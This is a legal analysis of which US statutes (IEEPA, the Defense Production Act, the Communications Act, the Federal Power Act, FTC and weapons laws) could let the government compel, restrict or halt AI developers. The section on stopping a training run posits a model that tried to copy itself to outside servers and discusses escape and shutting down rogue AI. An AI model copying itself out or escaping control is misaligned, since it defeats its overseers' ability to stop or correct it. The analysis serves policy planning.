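- **Nullify or void:** cancel a contract with a foreign company.
- **Prevent or prohibit:** ban a sale to a foreign buyer.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's use of these powers to end the Iran hostage crisis. Carter had canceled court orders that tied up Iranian assets for American creditors, and had required banks to hand the assets over. But freezing property does not make the government its owner, and IEEPA allows confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked.

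Besides imposing sanctions, Presidents have used IEEPA to restrict investment in China and some transfers of data abroad. Until recently, it was also the legal basis for all US export controls, according to Brookings' *IEEPA and its limits*.

A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations carry the same maximum prison term and fine as they do under export law. Federal law protects a company from lawsuits over anything it does in good faith to comply. A company that loses business because of an order is unlikely to get compensation, since courts have mostly rejected such claims.

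### What the tariff decision changed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6-3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The government based its case on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute.

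The Court accepted that "regulate" covers much of what a government does every day, but the government could not name any statute in which the word includes a power to tax. The majority also compared "regulate" with the provision's other eight verbs. It wrote that each describes a distinct step in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and it treated raising revenue as a different kind of power.

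The ruling leaves in place the IEEPA powers most relevant to AI. The majority described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of IEEPA, and it declined to say how far "regulate" extends beyond them. The President could probably still require developers to get a license before selling certain services to foreign buyers. But the government could not use IEEPA to tax each foreign subscription, and the Constitution separately forbids taxes on exports.

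The decision would help a developer challenge a more unusual order. CEI's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* argues that the decision matters mainly because the Court refused to treat foreign affairs as a reason to read extra discretion into a law. That fits the result, but only three justices rejected that reasoning directly. The developer would do better to rely on the majority's phrase about companies "engaged in foreign commerce", which doesn't describe a company that trains a model in Texas for its own use.

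### The exemptions for communications and information

Even if all three conditions hold, the President can't use IEEPA to "directly or indirectly" regulate two kinds of exchange. The original 1977 law exempted personal communications that don't transfer anything of value, such as a letter to a relative in Cuba. In 1988 Congress added a second exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, for importing or exporting "information or informational materials". Customs officers had been seizing books and magazines from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for such materials from Cuba.

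Congress widened the exemption in 1994. It now applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", whether or not money changes hands. The statute's examples include films, photographs, news wire feeds and CD-ROMs, and the list is not exhaustive. Beetlestone (2020) noted in *Marland v. Trump* that the congressional report on the 1994 law tied the exemption to information that the First Amendment protects, but also called for a "broad scope".

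Judge Beetlestone was ruling on Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department had written the ban to cover only dealings between businesses, such as hosting the app or offering it in an app store, and had formally exempted users' own messages. But she blocked the ban because it would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with users abroad. She read the word "indirectly" to mean that a court should look at an order's effect, though a rule that burdened information only tangentially could survive. She called the protected area an "IEEPA-free zone," a phrase Jeydel and Egan (2021) use in the title of *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*

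A second court agreed in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), where a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that TikTok would probably win under both exemptions. He had earlier treated the app as a "medium of transmission" for informational materials, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*. The government argued that the messages had value because TikTok profited from them. The judge replied that the substance of a conversation counts, not its value to the company carrying it, according to the law firm Wiley's *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*.

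Both rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021 before any appeals court ruled. Other judges may find the decisions persuasive but don't have to follow them.

### Are model weights information?

A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense of the word. The exemption covers "any information" in any format, and a CD-ROM can hold software as easily as an encyclopedia. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) reads the D.C. ruling as extending the exemption even to everyday data about TikTok's users. If a log of someone's viewing habits is exempt, a developer can reasonably argue that its weights are too.

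The government would answer that people read, watch or listen to everything on the list, while weights instruct a computer. The 1994 report's reference to the First Amendment supports this, because courts will probably give weights less protection than training code. LawAI considers the question unsettled. The government seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on it, and the TikTok decisions show how broadly a judge may read "information".

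The exemption has an exception for exports that the government already controls for national security reasons, but it is of limited use. Its text refers to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress replaced in 2018, so a developer could argue that the exception no longer covers anything new. And if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put weights back on its control list, it could stop an export without using IEEPA.

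### Are a model's answers information?

The case for exempting a model's answers is much stronger. An essay, a translation or a summary of the news is the kind of thing Congress wanted Americans to be free to send abroad. The exemption applies even if the developer charges for the answers, because it covers commercial exchanges. A subscription is a contract, not information, but canceling it cuts off the answers, which would be an indirect restriction under Judge Beetlestone's reasoning.

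The government's best reply is that the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a model's answer does not exist until a user asks for it. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit accepted the Treasury's limit and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. But the court gave the Treasury the kind of deference that *Loper Bright* has since ended, and the phrase does not appear in IEEPA, whose exemption covers "any information".

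An order would be easier to defend if it covered only what AI agents do for foreign customers. An agent that scans a company's network or operates its computers is providing a service, even if it also writes a report. The practical difficulty is that the same subscription often pays for both the service and the writing.

The exemption for personal communications would probably help developers less. A conversation with a machine may well not count as "personal", and the exemption doesn't cover communications that transfer anything of value, such as a working computer program.

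### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

BIS has already tried to use IEEPA for AI. On January 29, 2024, it published a proposed rule for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for the rule, relying on the national emergency that President Obama declared over cyberattacks in 2015.

As LawAI describes it, the proposal would have required cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were, keep records about them, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of an advanced model useful for cyberattacks. One reason for the proposal was that a Chinese company unable to buy advanced American chips because of export controls might rent them instead.

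The proposal fits the statute well because the threat came from foreign hackers, the rental contract gave a foreigner an interest, and a requirement to identify customers barely affects anyone's exchange of information. LawAI noted that it caused much less controversy than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to question developers. One likely reason is that it left American customers alone.

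The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but the identity checks kept part of their basis because they also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021. It is unclear whether Commerce still plans to finish the rule. In November 2026, BIS chose export controls to address the related problem of Chinese companies renting chips in other countries. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to identify every foreign customer, which these controls do not do.

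### Foreign customers, foreign investors and the test case

The same developer could be within IEEPA's reach for one purpose and outside it for another:

| Situation | What fails | What the government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses an American model | Possibly nothing, but the information exemption may apply | License or ban some services, and demand reports |
| Foreigners own a minority of the developer | The investors have an interest in their shares, but usually not in the model | Freeze the shares or limit what the investors receive |
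| The test-case developer trains and uses a model in-house | No foreigner has an interest in the model | Sanction foreigners who try to steal it |

LawAI suggests that the government could require American developers to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. A developer could avoid this requirement by selling only to Americans. Officials would have to connect the tests to a foreign threat, such as hackers in other countries, and defeat the argument that they were indirectly restricting information. The authority is contested. Ball and Frazier were right to dismiss IEEPA as a basis for reviewing every new model, but a rule limited to foreign sales would be easier to justify.

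Foreign investment in an American developer gives the government only limited authority over the developer. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that owning a company's shares does not by itself mean owning its assets. Similarly, in its sanctions programs, the Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked only if sanctioned people own at least half of it. The President can freeze a Gulf fund's 5% stake in a developer, but that stake would be a weak basis for telling the developer how to train its next model.

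The government could answer that "any interest" is deliberately broad and that *Global Relief* looked beyond legal ownership. That argument would be much stronger if the investor controlled the company, had a right to copy the model, or had lent money secured by the developer's chips. Even then, the order would have to deal with a foreign threat. Stopping an investor from obtaining the weights would meet that requirement, but stopping a training run because the model might escape would not.

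### Could the risk of theft bring in a domestic developer?

The test-case developer has no foreign customers or investors, but foreign spies may still want its model. That threat meets the second condition because it comes from abroad, and the national emergency declared in 2015 already covers foreign cyberattacks.

The government could try to meet the third condition by pointing out that IEEPA lets the President "prevent" an "acquisition" of property. Theft of the weights by a foreigner would be an acquisition. Presidents also regularly ban sales to countries such as Iran, even though the foreign buyer would gain an interest only through the sale. On this theory, the President could order the developer to protect its weights to a set standard, because poor security would let a foreigner acquire them.

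But the law requires that a foreigner "has" an interest in the property. An Iranian buyer would receive legal rights under a contract, but a thief has none, and someone who only hopes to steal a file has an even weaker claim. The theory would also cover every patent application, drug formula and customer database that a foreign spy might want, giving the President the power over domestic business that Congress withheld in 1977. A court would probably reject it. An order to stop training would be even harder to defend, because it would regulate how an American company makes something rather than who acquires it.

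Imported chips might give the government a better argument because buying them involves a real foreign transaction. Many of the most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and IEEPA expressly covers imports in which a foreigner has an interest. The President could try to admit such chips only if their eventual users agreed to guard their models against foreign theft. But no President has used IEEPA to set security standards for American companies in this way, and a developer that already had enough chips could ignore the condition.

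The government would have clearer authority if the weights were stolen. The President could sanction the thieves by freezing any property they had in the United States and forbidding Americans to do business with them, as past orders have done over stolen trade secrets. These sanctions would not recover the weights or let the government tell the developer what to do with its own copy.

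## What can Defense Production Act orders and money make AI companies do?

Unlike IEEPA orders, orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA) don't need a foreign interest. Title I of the DPA lets the government require an American company to fill government orders first, and Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. Congress wrote both titles to get the country more of what it needs for defense. They work much better when the government wants to buy something an AI company already sells than when it wants to change the product.

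### How a rated order works

A rated order is a contract that carries a priority rating. Before agencies can use ratings for a program, an official must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Executive Order 13603 gives that decision to the secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security, depending on the program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) requires a rated order to include a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that it is "certified for national defense use". Most rated orders have a DO rating. The higher DX rating is for programs that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense considers most urgent.

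The company must accept the order and fill it ahead of unrated work, even if it has already promised the capacity to someone else. Under the rule reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, it can't charge the government more than it would for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a rated order for servers can change a chipmaker's schedule. Willful refusal is punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court for an injunction.

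A company that can't meet the delivery date has to reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also refuse if:

- the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for something it doesn't supply;
- it makes the product only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

These three grounds come from a Commerce Department regulation, and Commerce can direct a company to accept the order anyway. The company would then have to argue that the DPA itself doesn't cover the order.

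Section 101 of the DPA (reproduced by FindLaw) excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power, so the government can use a rated order to make a company do a job, but not to make a particular engineer work on it. This could matter a lot at a frontier developer, where a few specialists may be hard to replace and could easily find other jobs.

### A rated order for computing power

LawAI mentions a suggestion that the government could use rated orders to get cloud computing in a crisis. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips. It rents 80,000 to a developer for a training run and 15,000 to other customers, and 5,000 are idle. After a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, the Department of Homeland Security places a DO-rated order for 25,000 chips for 30 days to search hospital software for flaws.

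The cloud company would use its idle chips first, because it has to change its schedule only when it can't otherwise deliver on time. It would still need 20,000 more chips. If it took them all from the developer, the training run would continue at three-quarters of its normal speed and finish about a week late. The government would pay the usual price for the chips. If the developer sued the cloud company for breach of contract, section 707 of the DPA would protect the cloud company.

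The order would bind the cloud company, not the developer. The developer could keep training on its other 60,000 chips or rent replacements elsewhere. It wouldn't have to let officials test the model, tell them what the model can do, or improve its security. The department would get computing power but no right to the developer's weights or data.

A developer that owned its chips would be better able to refuse rated orders. If it had never rented the chips out, it could refuse because it doesn't sell computing power. If it had rented some out in the past two years, it would generally have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had rented.

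### Allocations and the civilian market

The allocation power goes further, letting the government decide how companies distribute or use what they have. Subpart F of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* provides for three types of order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity, such as a tenth of its cloud servers, for future rated orders. An allotment limits how much of something a company can use for a particular purpose. A directive makes a company take or refrain from an action, which is why allocations come up in debates about halting a training run.

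Under Commerce's policy, officials can allocate something only if rated orders wouldn't get the government enough of it, or would severely disrupt the normal economy. They also can't take a disproportionate share of one company's civilian business. A serious chip shortage could meet the first condition if it held up defense programs. But if officials were worried only that a model was dangerous, there would be no shortage to justify an allocation, and Commerce would probably need to change the policy first.

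During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper this way. The power has hardly been used since the end of the Cold War. LawAI found no uses in that period, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an order "allocating" scarce masks and gloves for domestic use, which kept many of them from leaving the country. That order dealt with goods in short supply, so it is weak support for using allocations to regulate how companies develop AI. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, described the allocation language as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

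The DPA has an extra test for orders that "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". A plan that decided which American companies could buy advanced AI chips would need both findings, but taking 25,000 chips from one cloud company would not.

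### Hegseth's threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to let the military use its Claude model without the company's restrictions. Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon had originally agreed to contract terms that ruled out such uses, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

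Hegseth threatened either to use the DPA to make Anthropic tailor Claude to the military's needs or to cut ties with the company and label it a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. At the time, Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work, and a defense official told Axios, "we need them and we need them now".

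Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon blacklisted it without issuing a DPA order, so no court had to decide what Title I can make an AI developer do. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because to use the DPA the Pentagon would have had to argue that Claude was essential to the national defense, while blacklisting Anthropic meant treating the company as a danger to it.

### Existing product, new terms or a different model

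Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether an order is legal depends on what the government demands. The government's case is strongest when it wants the same product other customers get, but sooner. For example, if Anthropic's servers were overloaded, a rated order could put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers'. The government already uses priority ratings for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein considers this authority well established.

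It is much less clear whether the government can demand the same model on new terms. The Pentagon would argue that Claude without the contractual limits is still the same model, with the same weights and abilities. It could also use the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of its service, and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them.

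Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. But the rules on rated orders favor Anthropic, because they let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. The Pentagon would therefore need either an instruction from Commerce overriding that rule or a formal allocation. An allocation would be harder to justify because Claude was not scarce in the way that copper was in 1951. The military could get as much access to Claude as it wanted but objected to the terms. The authority is contested, and the government's case looks weaker than the wording about conditions suggests.

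The third possibility is an order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain tasks. Rozenshtein thinks a court would be more likely to see the result as a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that a company can be forced to accept contracts for things it doesn't normally make. Baker disagrees because he thinks Congress would have stated such a power clearly.

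The wording of section 101 supports Baker. It lets the President make any "capable" company accept an order, and Anthropic is capable of retraining its own model. But the President can require acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning the priority of defense orders over other work. That seems to let the President put defense orders first, but not redesign what a company sells.

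The government would have one good textual argument. The DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and retraining a model could count as development. But that definition mainly sets out what kinds of work the DPA covers, and it doesn't settle whether a company must take on work it has never offered.

In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own jurisdiction. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly lets it compel companies to act. But the Apple dispute suggests that judges may resist making a company build something it objects to.

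Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are expression and that forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic choices about content are protected speech, but it has not applied that idea to training an AI model. The argument would be harder to make about a model used only on classified military networks, since the public would never see its answers.

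If the government had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a judge to block it within days. Complying while it sued would have been much easier with an order about access than with one about retraining, because Anthropic could restore its contract terms as soon as it won, but the Pentagon might already have a copy of a retrained model by then.

### What Title III money can buy

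To use section 303, which covers purchases, commitments to buy and subsidies, the President must determine that:

- the product is essential to the national defense;
- American industry can't reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help;
- Title III is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it.

The money is for businesses in the United States or Canada, and in some cases Australia or the United Kingdom.

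The law also requires the President to notify congressional committees before making loans or guarantees above $50 million, and to get an act of Congress before spending more than that on a single shortfall under section 303. The President can waive these requirements during a declared national emergency, or to prevent a shortage that would severely impair the national defense. The Congressional Research Service reports that Presidents have used the section 303 waiver fairly regularly. President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026, so the threshold does little to stop a President who wants to spend more.

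Money is a more serious limit. The DPA Fund can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted funds from one fiscal year to the next, not counting money Congress appropriated during the year. Any excess goes back to the Treasury. This keeps the Pentagon from building up a large reserve for an AI emergency, though Congress can still appropriate any amount.

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding, more than twice what Congress has provided since fiscal 2020. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The Pentagon doesn't have this money yet. The stopgap law that funds the government until December 11 keeps most programs at their 2026 levels and bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding that year, according to GovCon Wire.

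Even the Pentagon's full $30.4 billion request would be small beside the AI industry's own spending. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The request equals about seven weeks of that spending, and the $750 million carryover cap equals about 30 hours. Amazon would have little reason to accept costly safety rules across its AI business in return for a subsidy, especially since most of the money is meant for other industries.

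Title III gives the government much more influence over smaller companies than over large ones. In July 2025 the rare earth miner MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would become its largest shareholder by buying $400 million of its preferred stock. The company cited section 303 as the basis for the deal, although the section doesn't explicitly mention buying shares. A $400 million stake in Amazon or a leading AI developer would give the government almost no influence.

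Suppliers to the AI industry could also use the money. In March 2023 President Biden authorized Title III spending on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging, the process of assembling chips into a usable unit. LawAI suggests that the government could attach conditions to this money that help it track or license AI hardware. For example, a packaging company might agree to report who buys its most advanced products in exchange for a subsidy, which would help officials find developers that hadn't identified themselves.

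Recently the administration has had other priorities for DPA money. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (October 2026) reported a plan to fund fuel refining. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described funding for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

### How H.R. 7688 would change these powers

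The Congressional Research Service reads the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) as limiting all of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. But the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026) appears to add the emergency condition only to the subsection on controlling general distribution in the civilian market. Read literally, the bill would require a declared emergency for a plan to ration AI chips among American companies, but not for an ordinary rated order for Claude or cloud computing.

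The emergency condition would also be fairly easy to meet. The government would have to use the power to address the declared emergency, but the 2015 declaration on foreign cyberattacks might already cover some AI risks. A new one-year limit on controlling civilian distribution, extendable by up to 180 days, could matter more than this condition.

The bill would also let the President issue orders under Title I only when he deems them "necessary" to promote the national defense, instead of "necessary or appropriate". It would raise the maximum fine for disobeying them from $10,000 to $100,000.

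The bill would both loosen and tighten Title III:

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending threshold | $50 million | $100 million |
| Section 303 spending above it | Needs an act of Congress, unless the President waives this | Needs only notice to Congress, with no waiver |
| Carryover cap | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Buying shares | No explicit rule | Government must hold less than 15% of the company |
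| Who makes the section 303 determination | The President | A member of an interagency committee |

Congress has not enacted any of this. When it extended the DPA in September, it changed only the expiry date, as the text from the Senate Appropriations Committee shows. H.R. 7688 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3 unless it passes first.

### What the orders and money add to each function

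Title III support is indirect for all six functions, because a company can avoid the conditions by declining the money. Title I varies more:

| Function | What Title I adds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Compel reporting | Little beyond information about filling the order; section 705 is the main power | None for general reporting |
| Compel testing | Officials can buy access to a model already on sale and test it themselves | Clear for access on the usual terms; contested for an unreleased model |
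| Restrict exports | An allocation could keep scarce chips in the country, as FEMA did with masks | Contested |
| Halt training | A rated order can delay a run on rented chips; stopping one would need an allocation | Contested |
| Secure weights | Officials could allocate chips only to developers that guard their weights | Contested |
| Take control | Officials can direct particular work, but the owners still run the company | Contested beyond ordinary orders |

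The test-case developer would have a good reason to refuse a rated order for its model. It has never sold the model, so it could rely on the exception for products a company makes only for its own use. Commerce could override that exception. The developer would then have to show that the DPA doesn't let the government demand a product that was never for sale. But if the developer trained the model on rented chips, the government could take some of those chips for defense work by sending the cloud company an order, and the developer would have no right to refuse.

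## Can the government order a training run to stop?

No federal statute expressly lets the government stop a company from training an AI model. To do so, officials would have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as rationing metal, shutting down radio stations or preventing blackouts. Most of these laws would work better against a model on sale to the public than against one still in training.

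Suppose the test-case developer is three weeks into a two-month training run, using its own chips in its own data center in Texas. One of its engineers tells the government that an early version of the model can design dangerous pathogens and has tried to copy itself to outside servers. The developer thinks it has the problem under control and refuses to pause. The government can't use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop the run, because no foreigner has an interest in the model. A rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) would do little to stop it, because the developer has never sold computing power.

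### Stopping training, internal use and public access

Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout a training run. If the government stopped the run in Texas, the company could keep using the latest copy, and could resume training from it as soon as the order ended.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore treats limits on training, post-training (later work that refines a model's behavior and skills) and inference (running a finished model) separately. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training it matter less than limits on running it. In the Texas case, the government would probably want to stop both training and inference, because the early version is already dangerous.

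An order can end public access to a model without stopping training. The June 2026 export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers, but the company's American staff could still use them and train new ones.

### Turning an allocation into a ban

The DPA's allocation power is probably the government's best option, but a weak one. Reserving scarce chips for companies that meet safety requirements wouldn't affect a developer that already has its chips. But LawAI also suggests that the government could order companies that don't meet the requirements to prioritize other work over potentially dangerous frontier models. The Commerce Department could issue this order to the Texas developer as a directive not to use its chips for the run, or as an allotment of zero chips for that purpose.

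The argument stretches the meaning of "allocate", which normally means dividing something among the people who need it. An order to leave chips idle gives them to nobody. The government could avoid this problem by assigning the chips to defense work, but only if it had real defense work for them to do.

The closest precedent for an allocation that shuts something down is from 1942, when the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close under a wartime law with allocation wording very similar to the DPA's. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government didn't owe the owners compensation. But the board had closed the mines to free miners and equipment for metals the military needed more, not because gold was dangerous.

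A second wartime case, *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), shows why that matters. The Supreme Court let the government cut off supplies to a heating oil dealer who had ignored the rationing rules, because oil sent to such a dealer might not reach the people entitled to it. The Court added that it would have seen the case very differently if officials had cut off the dealer for reasons unrelated to distributing oil. The Texas developer could quote that passage in court, because the government would be objecting to the model, not to who was getting the chips.

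Commerce could send a directive within days. It would probably have to change its allocation policy first, but the Defense Production Act lets agencies skip the usual 30-day comment period in "urgent and compelling circumstances". The authority is contested, and the developer would probably win in court, though its case would be weaker if the government had an actual defense program that needed the chips.

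### Closing "devices" under the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 would be faster if it applied, because the President could proclaim a national emergency and issue an order under the section on the same day. After the proclamation, the President may close or take control of radio stations. The section also covers "any device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" across a very wide range of frequencies, but only if the device is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

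Nearly all electronic equipment emits some radiation in that range, so LawAI thinks the definition could arguably include most of the computers and data centers that developers use. It suggests the President might be able to close the ones that run AI systems that can help with navigation.

That reading is a poor fit for the purpose of the wording. Congress added the part about devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could find American cities by following radio signals. A device is a navigational aid in this sense because of its signal. A pilot can follow a radio beacon from many miles away, but not the stray emissions from a server rack, even if the model running on it can give directions.

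President Roosevelt used section 606 in December 1941 to let a wartime board close or take over radio stations. No President has used it against computers. Section 606(d) covers wired networks, but only during a war or a threat of war. Cutting a data center's network connection wouldn't stop a training run inside the building, though doing so could make it harder for the model to escape.

The theory that section 606(c) lets the government stop a training run is too weak to really count as contested. If the government issued such an order anyway, the company might risk little by disobeying. The maximum fine for a company is $5,000, though an executive who willfully disobeyed could face up to a year in prison.

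### Cutting off the electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department give temporary orders about generating and delivering electricity during a war or an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as the power to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. The U.S. Code lets the department act "with or without notice, hearing, or report". The department has used the power for 39 events since 2000, mostly storms and heat waves.

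Some of these orders already deal with data centers. On May 17, 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, asked for permission to make data centers use their own backup generators during a heat wave. The energy secretary granted the request the next day in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). The order lasted three days and allowed this only as a last resort, shortly before or during power cuts to other customers.

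The PJM order shows how fast the government can act, but it was meant to free up electricity, not to stop the computers. A training run could continue on backup power. An order from the department telling a Texas utility to stop supplying a data center when there was plenty of electricity would be quite different.

The wording makes that hard to justify, because the department can "require" the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity, and a ban on delivery doesn't fit naturally into that list. The department could argue that it may direct how electricity flows in an emergency, which must sometimes mean sending some users less. But the Congressional Research Service couldn't find an order since 2000 requiring even a power plant to produce less.

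The definition of an emergency is a bigger obstacle. The statute lists surges in demand, shortages of electricity or fuel, and "other causes". Since May 2025 the Trump administration has used it to keep aging coal plants open. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, consider this a misuse of a power meant for war and sudden emergencies. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit struck down one of these orders, for a Michigan plant, and limited the power to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response" by the department.

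Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act does not let the Energy Department stop a training run just because the model is dangerous, since a model that draws its normal supply of electricity does not threaten grid reliability. The department would have a much better argument if the model had started attacking power companies.

Even a lawful order might not work quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system fast enough. In two recent events, data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues think going through the courts is the realistic way to force a shutdown if the companies involved won't act.

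A large training run is easier to find than a model already in use, which can run at many small sites, because training needs so many chips in one place or a few. It is also harder to run for long on emergency generators, although a developer with its own gas turbines might not need the grid at all. But a judge can't order a shutdown just because it would be wise. The government would have to identify a law that the developer was breaking or about to break.

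### Suing under consumer protection law

One possibility is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a federal judge to stop a practice while the case continues. A judge could rule within days, but a preliminary injunction often takes weeks.

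LawAI suggests that the FTC could treat releasing a model without proper safety practices as unfair, much as it has treated poor data security. The FTC can sue over harm that hasn't happened yet. It can also sue a company whose product gives other people the means to deceive consumers. The commission brought such a case in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, but set the resulting order aside in December 2025.

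The FTC has also made companies delete models, which goes further than pausing them. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models it had built from customers' images. It also banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, because false matches had led employees to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting.

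Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose these terms on a company that contested them. The FTC also objected to how the companies had obtained or used data, not to what a model might become able to do. If the Texas developer had trained on illegally collected personal data, the FTC might be able to get the model deleted even if it was safe.

Without a violation like that, the FTC would have little legal basis to act, because the developer has no customers and has made no promises to anyone. The commission would have to argue that everyone an escaped model might hurt is a consumer, and that the training run is an unfair practice toward all of them. A court would almost certainly reject that argument. If the developer started selling the model to the public without safeguards, the FTC's authority would be contested, but its case would be much stronger.

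### Injunctions under weapons laws

The Atomic Energy Act restricts the disclosure of "Restricted Data", which includes information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons. The category can cover information someone works out from public sources, so LawAI thinks an advanced model might produce Restricted Data without having seen anything secret. If the Energy Department believes someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to prevent it. In the *Progressive* case, a judge temporarily stopped publication the day after the government sued.

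The act's ban on disclosure applies to someone who communicates the data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that the data will be used that way. Keeping a model in a closed data center doesn't communicate the data to anyone. Even if the developer released the model, the government might struggle to prove that the developer had reason to believe the data would be used that way.

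LawAI suggests that the Energy Department could create a broader system by issuing a rule that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data, so their developers need permits. Issuing the rule would take too long to stop a run already under way, and developers would challenge it under the First Amendment. The rule also wouldn't help with the Texas model, which is dangerous because of pathogens and hacking rather than nuclear weapons.

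The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act fits the danger better. It bans knowingly developing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization do so. A 1998 law has similar rules for chemical weapons. Under both, the government can seek an injunction before an attack happens, and the chemical weapons law even covers "preparation" for a banned act.

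LawAI suggests that releasing a model that would help people make these weapons might count as knowing assistance, but it found no precedent for such a lawsuit. Most cases have involved people who had, or seemed to have, dangerous materials.

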